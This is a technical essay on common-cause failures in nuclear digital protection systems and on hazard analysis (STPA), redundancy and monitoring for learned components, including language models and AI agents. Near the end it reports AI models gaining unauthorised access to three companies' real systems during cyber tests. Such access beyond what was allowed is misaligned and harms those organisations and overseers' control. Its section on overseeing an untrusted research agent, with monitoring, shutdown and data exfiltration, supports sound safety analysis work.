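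A diverse backup need not meet the full standards for safety equipment. Many plants already have a separate system for when the normal trip fails, and they can use it as the backup if the same fault would not disable it. The NRC requires evidence that a standby system will work when needed, but it is less demanding about ordinary control systems in continuous use, presumably because a failure in those would soon be obvious.

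### Designs with fewer ways to go wrong

Designers can also reduce the number of possible failures before anyone analyses them. The NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* (RIL-1101) identifies weaknesses in organisations, development processes and designs that could contribute to hazards. It proposes corresponding conditions that would "reduce the hazard space", and suggests that reviewers could use these conditions as acceptance criteria.

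If a design condition prevents the hypothetical trip program from using past readings, the test rig can try every case in 18 minutes instead of 36,500 years. However, the program then cannot calculate how fast the pressure is rising, so the designers may have to set a more cautious pressure limit and accept more unnecessary trips.

Another condition could remove the fault triggered by two readings arriving close together. If the program collects each reading at a fixed point in a fixed cycle, a new reading cannot interrupt it while it is handling the previous one, so nobody has to predict which interruptions would cause trouble.

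The NRC staff favour applying such conditions early because digital systems have connections and dependencies that are harder to see than wires and pipes. The conditions limit the set of hazards but do not give a probability for those that remain, and RIL-1101 excludes risk calculation from its scope. A rule against using past readings prevents every fault that depends on them, but it does not prevent faults caused by a wrong pressure limit.

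### From required diversity to risk assessment

Regulators worried about common-cause failures before protection systems used software. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. In its 1971 design rules, the Commission told applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements".

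NRC staff submit policy questions to the agency's commissioners in SECY papers. In SECY-93-087 (April 1993), they proposed a policy for digital systems, and the Commission approved a modified version that July. Applicants had to analyse each common-cause failure for each event in the accident analysis. If a failure could disable a safety function, they had to provide a diverse means of performing either that function or a different function. They also needed separate displays and manual controls in the main control room. The Commission softened the policy by allowing realistic assumptions and backups that were not safety-grade.

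The policy did not let applicants argue that a common-cause failure in an important system added too little risk to justify a diverse backup. In August 2022 the NRC's executive director asked the Commission to allow such arguments (Dorman 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, SECY-22-0076). The Commission agreed on 25 May 2023. Applicants must still address every common-cause failure they postulate, but they may now show that it is "not risk significant" or that measures other than diversity are adequate. If they can show neither, they must provide a diverse backup.

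The Commission gave applicants more flexibility than its staff had proposed over the separate displays and controls in the control room. Industry had wanted to apply risk arguments to this equipment, but Dorman opposed this because operators without it could not perform critical safety functions by hand if the digital system failed. The Commission's edits in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* allow applicants to use risk information to choose which functions need these controls. They also allow a different approach if the plant offers an equivalent level of safety.

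To decide whether a common-cause failure is significant, analysts can compare a model in which it happens every time the system has to act with one in which it never happens. The failure does not count as significant if it adds less than 10⁻⁶ per year to the frequency of core damage and less than 10⁻⁷ per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. The applicant must also consider safety margins and other defences.

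For a simple case, let f be the number of demands a year, P the probability that the software fails on a demand, and q the probability that nothing else then prevents core damage. The increase in the frequency of core damage is

ΔCDF = f × P × q

The next table sets P to 1 and uses invented values for f and q.

| Function | Demands a year | q | Increase in core damage frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
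| Reactor trip, with operators as the only backup | 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Reactor trip, with a diverse system and operators | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| A function that the plant rarely needs | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Only the rarely needed function passes, so the risk option helps most with equipment that seldom has to act or whose failure the rest of the plant can easily handle. The trip system with a diverse backup exceeds the limit tenfold but could still satisfy the policy, because an applicant with an adequate diverse backup doesn't need the risk calculation. The two routes can lead to different results because a coping analysis assumes the backup works, while the risk calculation includes the chance that it fails.

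With operators as the only backup, the trip system would pass if P were below 10⁻⁴. If the diverse system were also a backup, P would only have to be below 0.1. About 46 failure-free demands could support that limit at 99 per cent confidence if the tests met the usual conditions.

Reviewers may accept a cautious failure probability below 1, but only with a technical basis and evidence of adequate defence in depth. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to quantify the probability of these failures, so staff would not approve calculations that relied on design techniques to lower that probability in highly safety-significant systems. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* repeated this view when industry asked to use best-estimate probabilities. Industry had objected that assuming certain failure could distort results when analysts combined it with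 pessimistic models of fires. The objection is reasonable for comparing risks, because combining pessimistic assumptions can make the wrong risk look largest, but the data needed to estimate the probabilities are still missing.

### Industry's case for hazard analysis

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, had pressed for the change. In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, its technical adviser Campbell (2022) argued that the worries behind the 1993 policy no longer applied. In 1993, plants had little experience with digital protection and few standards for developing software, but aviation, car manufacturing and other industries had since gained the experience and developed the standards.

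Campbell also argued that requiring diverse systems could make plants less safe. Extra equipment adds complexity and costs money to design and maintain, so plants may keep obsolete controls instead of replacing them. He gave no figures for the cost of diversity, but he reported that one utility's digital upgrades to feedwater and turbine controls had cut the rates of reactor trips associated with those controls by 74 to 95 per cent. These reductions are good evidence that digital equipment can prevent unnecessary shutdowns. But the figures come from control systems outside the safety category and do not measure how often a digital protection system would miss a necessary trip.

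Campbell's argument about requirements is stronger. He cited EPRI research that found errors in system requirements to be the leading contributor to the nuclear plant events it studied. A backup built to the same wrong requirement repeats the error, whereas a hazard analysis might find it first. A backup that measures something else or takes a different action might also avoid the error, so the argument is weaker against functional diversity than against a second program for the same task. Campbell called diversity complementary to hazard analysis and wanted engineers to use it where analysis showed a need.

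The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) turned this position into a method in NEI 20-07, *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure*. The July 2023 draft sets out a safety case, a structured argument that connects claims to evidence. Much of the evidence comes from two EPRI methods, HAZCADS and the Digital Reliability Analysis Methodology (DRAM).

HAZCADS supplies the unsafe control actions and targets for reducing their risk. Analysts treat an unsafe control action as a common-cause failure if it can occur in several redundant divisions and affects core damage or a large early release. They then use DRAM to look for loss scenarios that could produce the unsafe control action, and apply safeguards to each cause according to the risk.

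For the four divisions, the first stage would very probably identify a missing trip command as a common-cause failure. The second stage, like any search for loss scenarios, can miss a scenario that nobody has thought of. If all the safeguards addressed particular causes, that scenario could leave the fault in place.

The Nuclear Energy Institute concludes that its process identifies the "most likely and credible" common-cause failures, which is a weaker claim than identifying all of them. The claim assumes that analysts can tell which failures are likely, but NRC staff say that experience does not yet support assigning probabilities to such failures.

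When NEI submitted the draft, its *Request for Review of Nuclear Energy Institute Draft Technical Report NEI 20-07* (Campbell, 2023) said that NEI planned to seek the NRC's endorsement after considering the staff's comments. NEI also asked the NRC to keep most of the draft confidential. The NRC refused in a letter dated 12 February 2024, *Nuclear Energy Institute Technical Report NEI 20-07, Draft Revision E*, partly because much of the material was already public. Revision 9 of the NRC's own guidance, issued that May, did not list NEI 20-07 among the relevant documents. Unless the NRC approves the method, an applicant has to justify it case by case.

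### How complete must the analysis be?

Under the draft of Revision 9, if an applicant relied on a hazard analysis to justify an alternative to diversity, reviewers would have needed independent confirmation that the analysis was "correct and complete". NEI objected that even a traditional accident analysis includes only the most credible and limiting events, not every possible one. It proposed instead that applicants should consider "a sufficient range of hazards".

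The NRC staff replied that the traditional approach includes diversity and several layers of defence because nobody can ensure that a design is free of common-cause failures. They wanted more confidence in the analysis when an applicant relies on it in place of some of those protections. The final wording requires applicants to demonstrate that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete", but does not require the independent confirmation. It avoids demanding an impossible proof, but leaves reviewers to decide what counts as sufficient.

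NRC staff had considered this problem in 2021, after their STPA exercises. If the case for a safety system without diversity rested mainly on STPA or a similar method having found every significant hazard, they wanted assurance comparable to that under the existing criteria, with an extra margin because they lacked expertise in the new approach. As Thomas and colleagues record, the staff listed six sources of uncertainty:

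- They had no experience of using STPA effectively on a system of this kind.
- Reviewers had no guidance for evaluating such an application.
- Applicants had no NRC guidance for preparing one.
- The results depended on the competence of people throughout the supply chain, including auditors, and the NRC had no specific criteria for judging it.
- The requirements given to the analysts might be poor, and later design and coding could introduce new hazards.
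- Nobody had established what other evidence the safety case would need.

Training, pilot projects and written guidance could resolve much of the uncertainty about experience and competence. The staff recommended working on a real project with help from an STPA expert, and suggested that the licensing of reactor operators could be a model for judging analysts. Industry can fairly argue that a regulator's unfamiliarity with a method is not evidence against it. Some participants at the NRC's leadership seminars thought that STPA appeared able to handle software common-cause failure.

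Even with expert reviewers, uncertainty about the remaining evidence would persist. Engineers still have to verify that the finished program always meets the requirements that STPA produces. The staff believed that current verification practice would be inadequate without diversity to reduce the uncertainty. A diverse backup can still work when analysts have missed a scenario or testers have missed a fault, provided the backup does not share the problem. A hazard analysis cannot provide this protection once a failure occurs, so replacing the backup with a better analysis removes a defence against errors in the analysis.

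### Britain's cap on reliability claims

Britain's nuclear industry has dealt with the same uncertainty by capping the reliability that engineers may claim. As Littlewood and Strigini described, it never assumed a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. This gives the software some credit, whereas the NRC's calculation gives it none when P is set to 1. With the invented figures above, a trip system with operators as its only backup would add 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency if its software had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, which would put it right at the American threshold. Engineers still need evidence for whatever figure they claim.

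A cap also leads designers to use diverse systems when the plant needs very high reliability. The target for Sizewell B's protection as a whole was a thousand times lower than the cap, so engineers could not meet it with the software-based primary system alone. They also needed credit for the secondary system, which does not depend on software.

The British cap and the American coping analysis both limit how much a plant depends on the skill of its analysts. Even if a team applied STPA to the primary system and found no remaining way for it to miss a trip, a British engineer could claim no better than 10⁻⁴ for its software, and an American engineer relying on a coping analysis would still assume that the system failed.

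## What STPA can and cannot bound in learned components

The trip program in the earlier examples has a written design. Engineers may not find its faults, but each one is in the code or the requirements, where somebody could correct it. A learned component differs because its behaviour comes from training on data.

Developers build a pedestrian detector for a car's emergency brake without writing the rule that turns an image into an answer. They collect camera images, label the people in them, and run a training program that adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the detector's answers mostly match the labels.

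### What changes when behaviour is trained

The developers can write "detect every pedestrian" as a requirement, but they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so they train the detector on labelled images instead. These images are a tiny sample of what the camera will see. Without a definition, a reviewer can compare the detector with its requirement only one image at a time, by having a person look at the image and give the right answer.

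Faults are also harder to locate in learned components. At Palo Verde, engineers could trace the problem to one mistranslated requirement. If a detector misses a person in a long yellow raincoat, the code that runs it may be correct, and no single weight is wrong. The developers can retrain it with pictures of raincoats, but this changes weights that the detector also uses for all other images, so it may begin to miss people it used to detect.

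Errors depend on the inputs in both ordinary software and learned components. Developers of a trip program treat any wrong output as a defect to remove, but developers of a learned detector expect some wrong answers even after they have done everything well. This makes it hard to follow Thomas's advice to fix known software errors instead of assigning them a probability. The detector's developers know that errors remain but cannot fix them all, so somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

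### Hazardous behaviour without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a car industry standard for this problem. It covers systems that can behave dangerously even when they are free of the faults covered by an older standard, ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, engineers evaluate whether the intended function is good enough, rather than assuming it is safe and looking for departures from it, as they do under ISO 26262.

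ISO calls a weakness of this kind a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a limit on performance, such as the range of a sensor. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. In one of the standard's examples, a car on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene caused the mistake. ISO accepts that such weaknesses could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because the remedies differ.

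An accident may need several conditions at once. Another of ISO's examples is a motorway driving assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, the assistant must steer wrongly, the driver must be inattentive, and the camera must fail to detect this. Low sun ahead could contribute to two of these conditions by dazzling the assistant's forward camera and making the driver put on sunglasses, which hide the eyes from the driver-facing camera. An analyst who put the three conditions under an AND gate and multiplied their individual probabilities would miss this shared cause.

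ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Ansys, which sells simulation software, describes the standard's main aim as finding unknown hazardous scenarios. Finding one makes the car safer only if someone then changes the design or restricts how the car is used, and the number found does not show how many are left.

The standard does not demand a complete list. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers have to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown hazardous ones. The second requirement bounds a probability, and the evidence for it can be statistical. One type of target ISO mentions is an endurance run of a set length without hazardous behaviour. As an invented example, if the acceptable rate were one hazardous event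 in 100,000 hours, the zero-failure formula would require a run of about 300,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence, with the usual conditions on the evidence, and the count would start again if the detector were retrained.

Developers can also limit the car's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which its driving system is designed to work. For example, they might limit it to dry roads, daylight and speeds below 50 kilometres an hour. A narrow domain removes many hazardous scenarios without anyone having to find them, much as a rule against using past readings removes faults from a trip program.

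However, people describe the domain in words such as "daylight" and "dry", while the detector's errors depend on patterns in the image. A person carrying a large mirror across a dry street at noon is inside the domain, but the detector may still miss them. The car also has to recognise when it is leaving the domain, and it may need the same sensors to do so. ISO gives the example of a sensor blocked by ice.

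The standard is still developing. In July 2026 ISO began a study of a working draft for a new edition.

### An emergency brake with a learned detector

Suppose a car's emergency braking controller receives a signal from the detector and can give one command, "brake". The loss is death or injury. There are two hazards:

- H-1: The car is too close to a pedestrian to avoid a collision.
- H-2: The car slows sharply in traffic when nothing requires it to.

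The table applies the standard STPA types of unsafe control action to the command. X is a time the designers have to set.

| How "brake" is unsafe | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A pedestrian is in the car's path | H-1 |
| Given | The path is clear and another car is close behind | H-2 |
| Given too late | The pedestrian entered the path more than X seconds ago | H-1 |
| Given too weakly | The car cannot stop in the remaining distance | H-1 |
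| Stopped too soon | The car is still moving towards the pedestrian | H-1 |
| Held too long | The pedestrian has gone and traffic is approaching from behind | H-2 |

The table does not depend on how the car detects pedestrians, so an older system that used radar and a hand-written rule would have the same six rows. The contexts describe the road rather than the image, so training adds no new ones. ISO's example of a misread road sign belongs in the second row, although the analyst could have written that row without thinking of road signs.

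The difference appears when the analyst asks why the controller might not brake for a pedestrian. The analyst looks in four places in the control loop, and training mainly affects one of them, the feedback, where the scenario is "pedestrian not detected".

An analyst can work out much of what that phrase covers by reading the hand-written rule. If the rule ignores radar echoes below a certain strength, the analyst can ask which people return weak echoes. The learned detector has no such rule to read. The analyst can suggest low sun, rain on the lens, dark clothing, a wheelchair, a child half hidden by a parked car or a person pushing a bicycle, but cannot tell from the weights which of these matter or what else does.

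Combinations make the list longer, since 20 conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Testing each combination for ten minutes on a track would take about 20 years. Testers can save most of that time by covering every combination of any three conditions, because a single run includes 1,140 such combinations and a few dozen well-chosen runs can include them all. This shortcut assumes that no miss needs four or more conditions together and that the 20 conditions are the right ones, and the tests don't establish either assumption.

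Looking at more images of the same person may not help much either. Suppose the detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in a single image, and the camera takes 20 images in the two seconds before the car must brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a person in all 20 would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If the misses all came from people whom the detector cannot recognise in any image, the chance would still be 1 in 100. The actual chance lies between these figures, and a test on single images does not show where.

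The detector also creates a conflict that the trip system did not have. In every context in the trip command's table, at least one of tripping and not tripping was safe. A detector typically produces a score rather than a yes or no. Suppose it sometimes gives a pedestrian a score of 0.4 and sometimes gives a shadow the same score. Then braking risks H-2, not braking risks H-1, and the controller has no further information. Designers can lower the score at which the car brakes, which reduces missed pedestrians but increases false braking. STPA reveals the conflict, but designers need error rates to resolve it.

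### Where the finite list ends

The braking system still has finite lists of control actions and of ways they can be unsafe. Less of the analysis applies to other uses of trained components.

| Step of STPA | Learned sensor behind fixed commands | Learned control policy | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pedestrian detector for an emergency brake | Trained network that flies a drone | Language model that writes and runs programs |
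| Losses and hazards | Short list | Short list | Short list, but harder to choose |
| Control actions | Short list | Short list of outputs | Open-ended |
| Unsafe control actions | Short list | Too many contexts to check | Open-ended |
| Loss scenarios | Open-ended | Open-ended | Open-ended |

Loss scenarios were open-ended for conventional software too. With a learned sensor, engineers lose the ability to narrow them by reading the design.

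A control policy is the rule that chooses a controller's next action. A trained policy for a drone might set the speed of four motors many times a second. It has only four outputs, but whether a motor setting is safe depends on the drone's position, speed and tilt, on the wind, and on the settings that follow. If ten of these quantities mattered and the analyst divided each into only ten ranges, the table would have 10¹⁰ contexts. The analyst can shorten the table by treating a whole manoeuvre, such as "avoid the tree", as one control action, but it then no longer describes the commands that the network gives.

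An agent that can write and run its own programs has an open-ended list of control actions. Developers can make the list short again by having the agent act only through a gateway that accepts a few kinds of request, such as reading a file, sending a message or running a program. Every effect the agent has on the outside then falls under one of these kinds, just as every wrong trip vote is either missing or false. But "run a program" covers both adding two numbers and deleting a database. Whether that request is hazardous depends on what the program contains, and developers cannot list every program the agent might write.

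Losses are harder to choose for a general-purpose agent because it has no single job. Engineers know what a reactor trip system is for, so they can identify a missed trip as dangerous. People may use the agent for purposes its developers never considered, and each use may bring its own losses.

### Extending STPA to machine learning

By 2023, at least 31 papers had described applying STPA to systems with learned components. DeepSTPA, a method introduced that year, extends the control structure to include the development process that produces the model. This lets analysts identify causes they can address, such as a training set with few nighttime images, but it does not make the list of triggering conditions finite.

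Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to broaden the early steps of STPA. Their example was a chatbot that recommends walking trails, which they chose because it looks harmless. With its help, they listed who the chatbot might affect, from walkers to local businesses, then the losses each might suffer and the hazards that could lead to those losses.

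| Stage | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| People and organisations affected | 20 |
| Losses | 145 |
| Hazards before merging | 1,159 |
| Hazards after merging, with human supervision | 50 |

The model produced the hazards within minutes for less than two dollars. Hong and colleagues would not have expected some of them, such as recommending a trail in an ecologically sensitive area. A wide search like this is a sensible first step when nobody is sure what the losses are.

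The merging needs care, though. Leveson and Thomas advise about seven to ten hazards, so 50 is still a long list. One of the 50 combines a hazard that harms plants and animals (trails in sensitive areas) with one that can kill a walker (trails in hazardous conditions). Many other entries, such as poor personalisation, are not safety matters, and a reviewer could overlook a serious hazard among them.

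The later steps were more useful. Hong and colleagues had planned a dashboard from which an operator would monitor the chatbot. When they asked how that control could go wrong, they found nothing to ensure that the operator would look at the dashboard or keep responding after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms, and a monthly check with the operator. They also treated a change of model version as a control action that data scientists can take too early or too late. People have only a few such actions, so analysts can list them all even though they cannot list all of the model's own errors.

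Their work presents an argument and an example. Like the earlier test of GPT-4o on an aircraft's brakes, it does not show how much the model misses. Hong and colleagues warn that developers without safety training may do a more superficial analysis if a model does most of the work.

### Searching for loss scenarios by experiment

If analysts cannot derive the scenarios from a design, they can look for them in tests. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, developed a version of STPA for reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards a policy for good results and adjusts it to earn more reward. It keeps the first step of STPA and changes the rest:

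1. The analysts define losses, hazards and constraints as usual.
2. They divide the mission into subtasks, mainly by time, since they cannot divide the network into parts.
3. They train the policy on the whole mission, then test it on each subtask.
4. They ask how the policy's behaviour in each subtask could be unsafe, using the usual types of unsafe control action.
5. They disturb the subtask with wind, sensor noise, delays and similar conditions, and look for patterns in the failures.
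6. They use the results to set operating limits and to change the training, then repeat the process.

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that delivers a package through a forest and had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. After training it for 20 million steps, they tested how well it flew around a single tree in increasing wind, with 20 flights for each condition. The table gives their success rates and an invented share of real flights at each wind speed.

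| Wind, metres per second | Success rate in tests | Share of real flights (invented) | Failures as a share of all real flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| 2.25 | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| 4.5 | 95% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 55% | 9% | 4.1% |
| 18 | 40% | 1% | 0.6% |

The drone's difficulty with wind is too large to be chance, and tests in calm air alone would have missed it. In a separate test without wind, a group of three trees reduced the success rate to 90 per cent (two failures in 20 flights).

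The evidence from Senczyszyn and colleagues does not support their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in training. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. There was one failure at 4.5 metres per second, which raises that limit to 22 per cent. In calm air, the drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree on flights that they counted as successes, although they list this as a hazard in their own analysis.

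The unsafe control actions added little in this case. One of them, that the policy fails to provide obstacle avoidance when the drone approaches an obstacle, nearly repeats the hazard of flying too close. The useful information came from the tests, and an engineer might have varied the wind without using STPA. Senczyszyn and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary testing. They planned extra training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether these changes worked.

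### What coverage a search can claim

The failure rate in a search depends on which conditions the testers choose. If they give the five wind speeds in the table equal weight, the drone fails on 22 per cent of flights. If they weight the speeds by the invented mix of real flights, it fails on about 5.7 per cent. Testers who concentrate on difficult conditions will find more failures, but they have to reweight the results before using them as a prediction.

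On the same figures, if the operational design domain excludes winds above 4.5 metres per second, the operator loses a tenth of its flights and the failure rate on the rest falls to 1.0/0.9, or about 1.1 per cent. This is a large improvement for a simple rule, but the estimate is very uncertain because there were so few test flights.

A grid of tests covers only the tested points unless something is known about how the system behaves between them. A drone that copes with winds of 4 and 5 metres per second can reasonably be expected to cope with 4.5. Image detectors are less predictable. A detector that recognises a person in two similar images may still miss the same person in a third, and ISO lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour.

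Senczyszyn and colleagues describe eight kinds of disturbance, including fog, moving obstacles and slow motors. Testing every combination at five levels each would require 5⁸, or 390,625, conditions, and 20 flights per condition would make 7.8 million flights. At one second per simulated flight, a single computer would need about 90 days. They reported results for six conditions in one of three subtasks, so they could test many more conditions in a practical amount of computing time.

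Even a complete grid would not cover a ninth kind of disturbance, such as wet leaves that the laser sensor misreads. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the method is not guaranteed to find all loss scenarios, and that real flights may reveal some that a simulation cannot produce.

A search can therefore support a claim such as "no failures in these conditions, at this spacing, in this simulator". It finds failures that developers can fix or avoid, but developers still need random tests that match real use to bound the probability of failures it missed.

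### STPA for frontier AI

Frontier AI models, the most advanced general-purpose models, have the most open-ended actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that frontier AI developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, discussions with experts and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of an AI agent that does research inside a company. The agent's trustworthiness is unknown, and other software and people oversee its work.

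Mylius used a control structure that covers the company around the model, including its staff, monitoring software and file storage, and did not try to list everything the model might do. A control action is something such as shutting the agent down. People or conventional software take many of these actions, so they are much easier to list than the agent's own.

The analysis began with six losses and 18 hazards, and Mylius traced one hazard, the transfer of confidential data to outsiders, to its causes. The causes of four selected unsafe control actions included technical, human and organisational problems. In one scenario, staff detect a problem but delay the shutdown because the research is urgent, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. Testing the model alone would not reveal this cause.

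Another method might also have found it. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic approaches might produce similar results, but did not apply one to the same system. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence against less formal analysis.

Mylius also proposes building a safety case from the results. Its top claim, that the system is safe to deploy, rests on claims that each loss is prevented. Those rest on claims about hazards, then control actions, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and finally on evidence that safeguards are in place. This makes the argument easy to trace and update, because reviewers can see which claims depend on a safeguard when it changes.

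But each level of the argument assumes that the list below it is complete. Suppose the analysts find 95 per cent of what belongs on each of the five lists, and nothing missed at one level turns up at another. They then cover 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, of the loss scenarios. If an open-ended list of actions reduces one of those figures to 50 per cent, the total falls to 41 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but they show that the structure of the argument does not make up for a gap in any list. The pattern can build confidence that nothing has been missed, as Mylius says, but only as far as there is separate evidence for each list.

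Mylius cites a trial of STPA at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. According to the account of the trial, doing the analysis in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that STPA can be worth a modest effort, but the estimate relies on hindsight, and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, co-wrote the account. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a similar trial on one threat, record the effort it takes, and compare the results with those of their current methods.

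Mylius draws the system boundary around the company, with the public internet outside it, and the agent reaches the web only through a browser shown in the diagram. In a real deployment, engineers have to check that no other connection exists. If they draw a test system as isolated when it is not, the later steps of STPA will not correct the mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

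## Redundant models and independent monitors for learned components

Nobody can list every condition in which a learned pedestrian detector will miss someone, but engineers can add a second channel that brakes the car when the detector fails. That channel could be another trained detector or a much simpler mechanism that only checks whether the car can still stop in time.

### Why separately trained models share mistakes

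A second detector helps only if it detects most of the people the other one misses. But separately trained detectors can make the same mistakes, as can programs written by separate teams.

One reason is shared training data. If both teams use the same public collection of street images, and nobody in it is carrying a large mirror, neither detector can learn from it what such a person looks like. Shared labels can do more damage, because they take the place of a specification. Suppose the people who labelled the images did not count a worker crouching over a manhole as a pedestrian. Every detector that learns to reproduce their labels perfectly will ignore crouching workers.

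The detectors may also share a network architecture. If both shrink the camera image to the same size before processing it, a distant child may take up too few pixels for either to detect. Finally, some inputs are hard for any model. On a rainy night, the image may contain almost no information about a person in dark clothes, and training cannot recover the missing information.

Training from different random initial weights changes some of the errors but removes none of these causes. Separate data and separate labellers help more. A thermal camera helps in another way, because people who are hard to see in ordinary light are often easy to see by their heat. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this lowers the covariance between how difficult an input is for one channel and how difficult it is for the other.

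Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that combining several models can improve results, but argue that nobody can validate a claim that the models fail independently. Experiments can at least show whether models tend to make the same mistakes.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

The largest experiments use language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same test questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

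| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected from random wrong answers | Average agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

This measure matters for a system that compares two outputs and stops only if they differ. In one pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave different wrong answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

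The average agreement is less surprising than it looks against the random baseline. A good exam question includes a tempting wrong answer, so even two students who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. The gap between 33 and 60 per cent therefore does not measure the effect of shared training.

On the Hugging Face questions, agreement between two models was 6.6 percentage points higher if the same company had made both, and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, having the same maker added only 2.2 points. Models of similar size also agreed more. Even after allowing for these factors, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. Their figures for Helm imply agreement of about 60 per cent for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 per cent if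 both are one standard deviation more accurate. Goel and colleagues, whose work Kim and colleagues review, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Buying the second model from another company therefore gives only modest protection, especially if both models are good. Two good models can still let fewer errors through than two poor ones, because they are less often both wrong. For example, suppose two poor models are both wrong on 20 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those. Comparing their answers then misses an error on 10 per cent of questions. If two good models are both wrong on 5 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on three-quarters of those, the comparison misses an error on fewer than 4 per cent.

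If either of two detectors can apply the brakes, the important figure is how often both are wrong, whether or not they make the same error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, each model would have had to be wrong on about 89 per cent of the questions to produce that many joint failures. That would be hardly better than guessing, since each of the 160 questions had ten possible answers.

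Some of those 160 questions may have a mistake in the official answer, in which case the models were right to disagree with it. Others must have been hard for every model. On some questions, only about a quarter of the models chose the most common wrong answer, close to what random choice would produce, while on others all 37 chose it.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and independent rankings, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation, about 20 per cent received none. Part of that difference is reasonable, since a good ranking should put an unsuitable applicant near the bottom every time. But an applicant whom one firm's model wrongly rejects cannot rely on the other 19 firms' models to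 correct the mistake.

### Programs written by different models

Trained models can also write the programs for a redundant system. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They used the original missile interceptor specification and combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 configurations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

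| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Students | Coding agents |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |

Most of the agents' programs were very reliable, but joint failures were still 3.7 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language or the agent did not solve the problem. There were 419 inputs on which at least two Python programs failed, and the counts for Rust and Pascal were the same.

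Ron and colleagues traced most of the faulty programs to the same geometric error. Under the specification, the programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may also contain them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, but a circle about as wide as the distance between the outer two would contain all three.

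Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, but the results varied widely between groups. 11,844 groups had no failures, while the other 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419. Voting removed nearly all the unusual mistakes but did almost nothing about the common one when two members of a group shared it.

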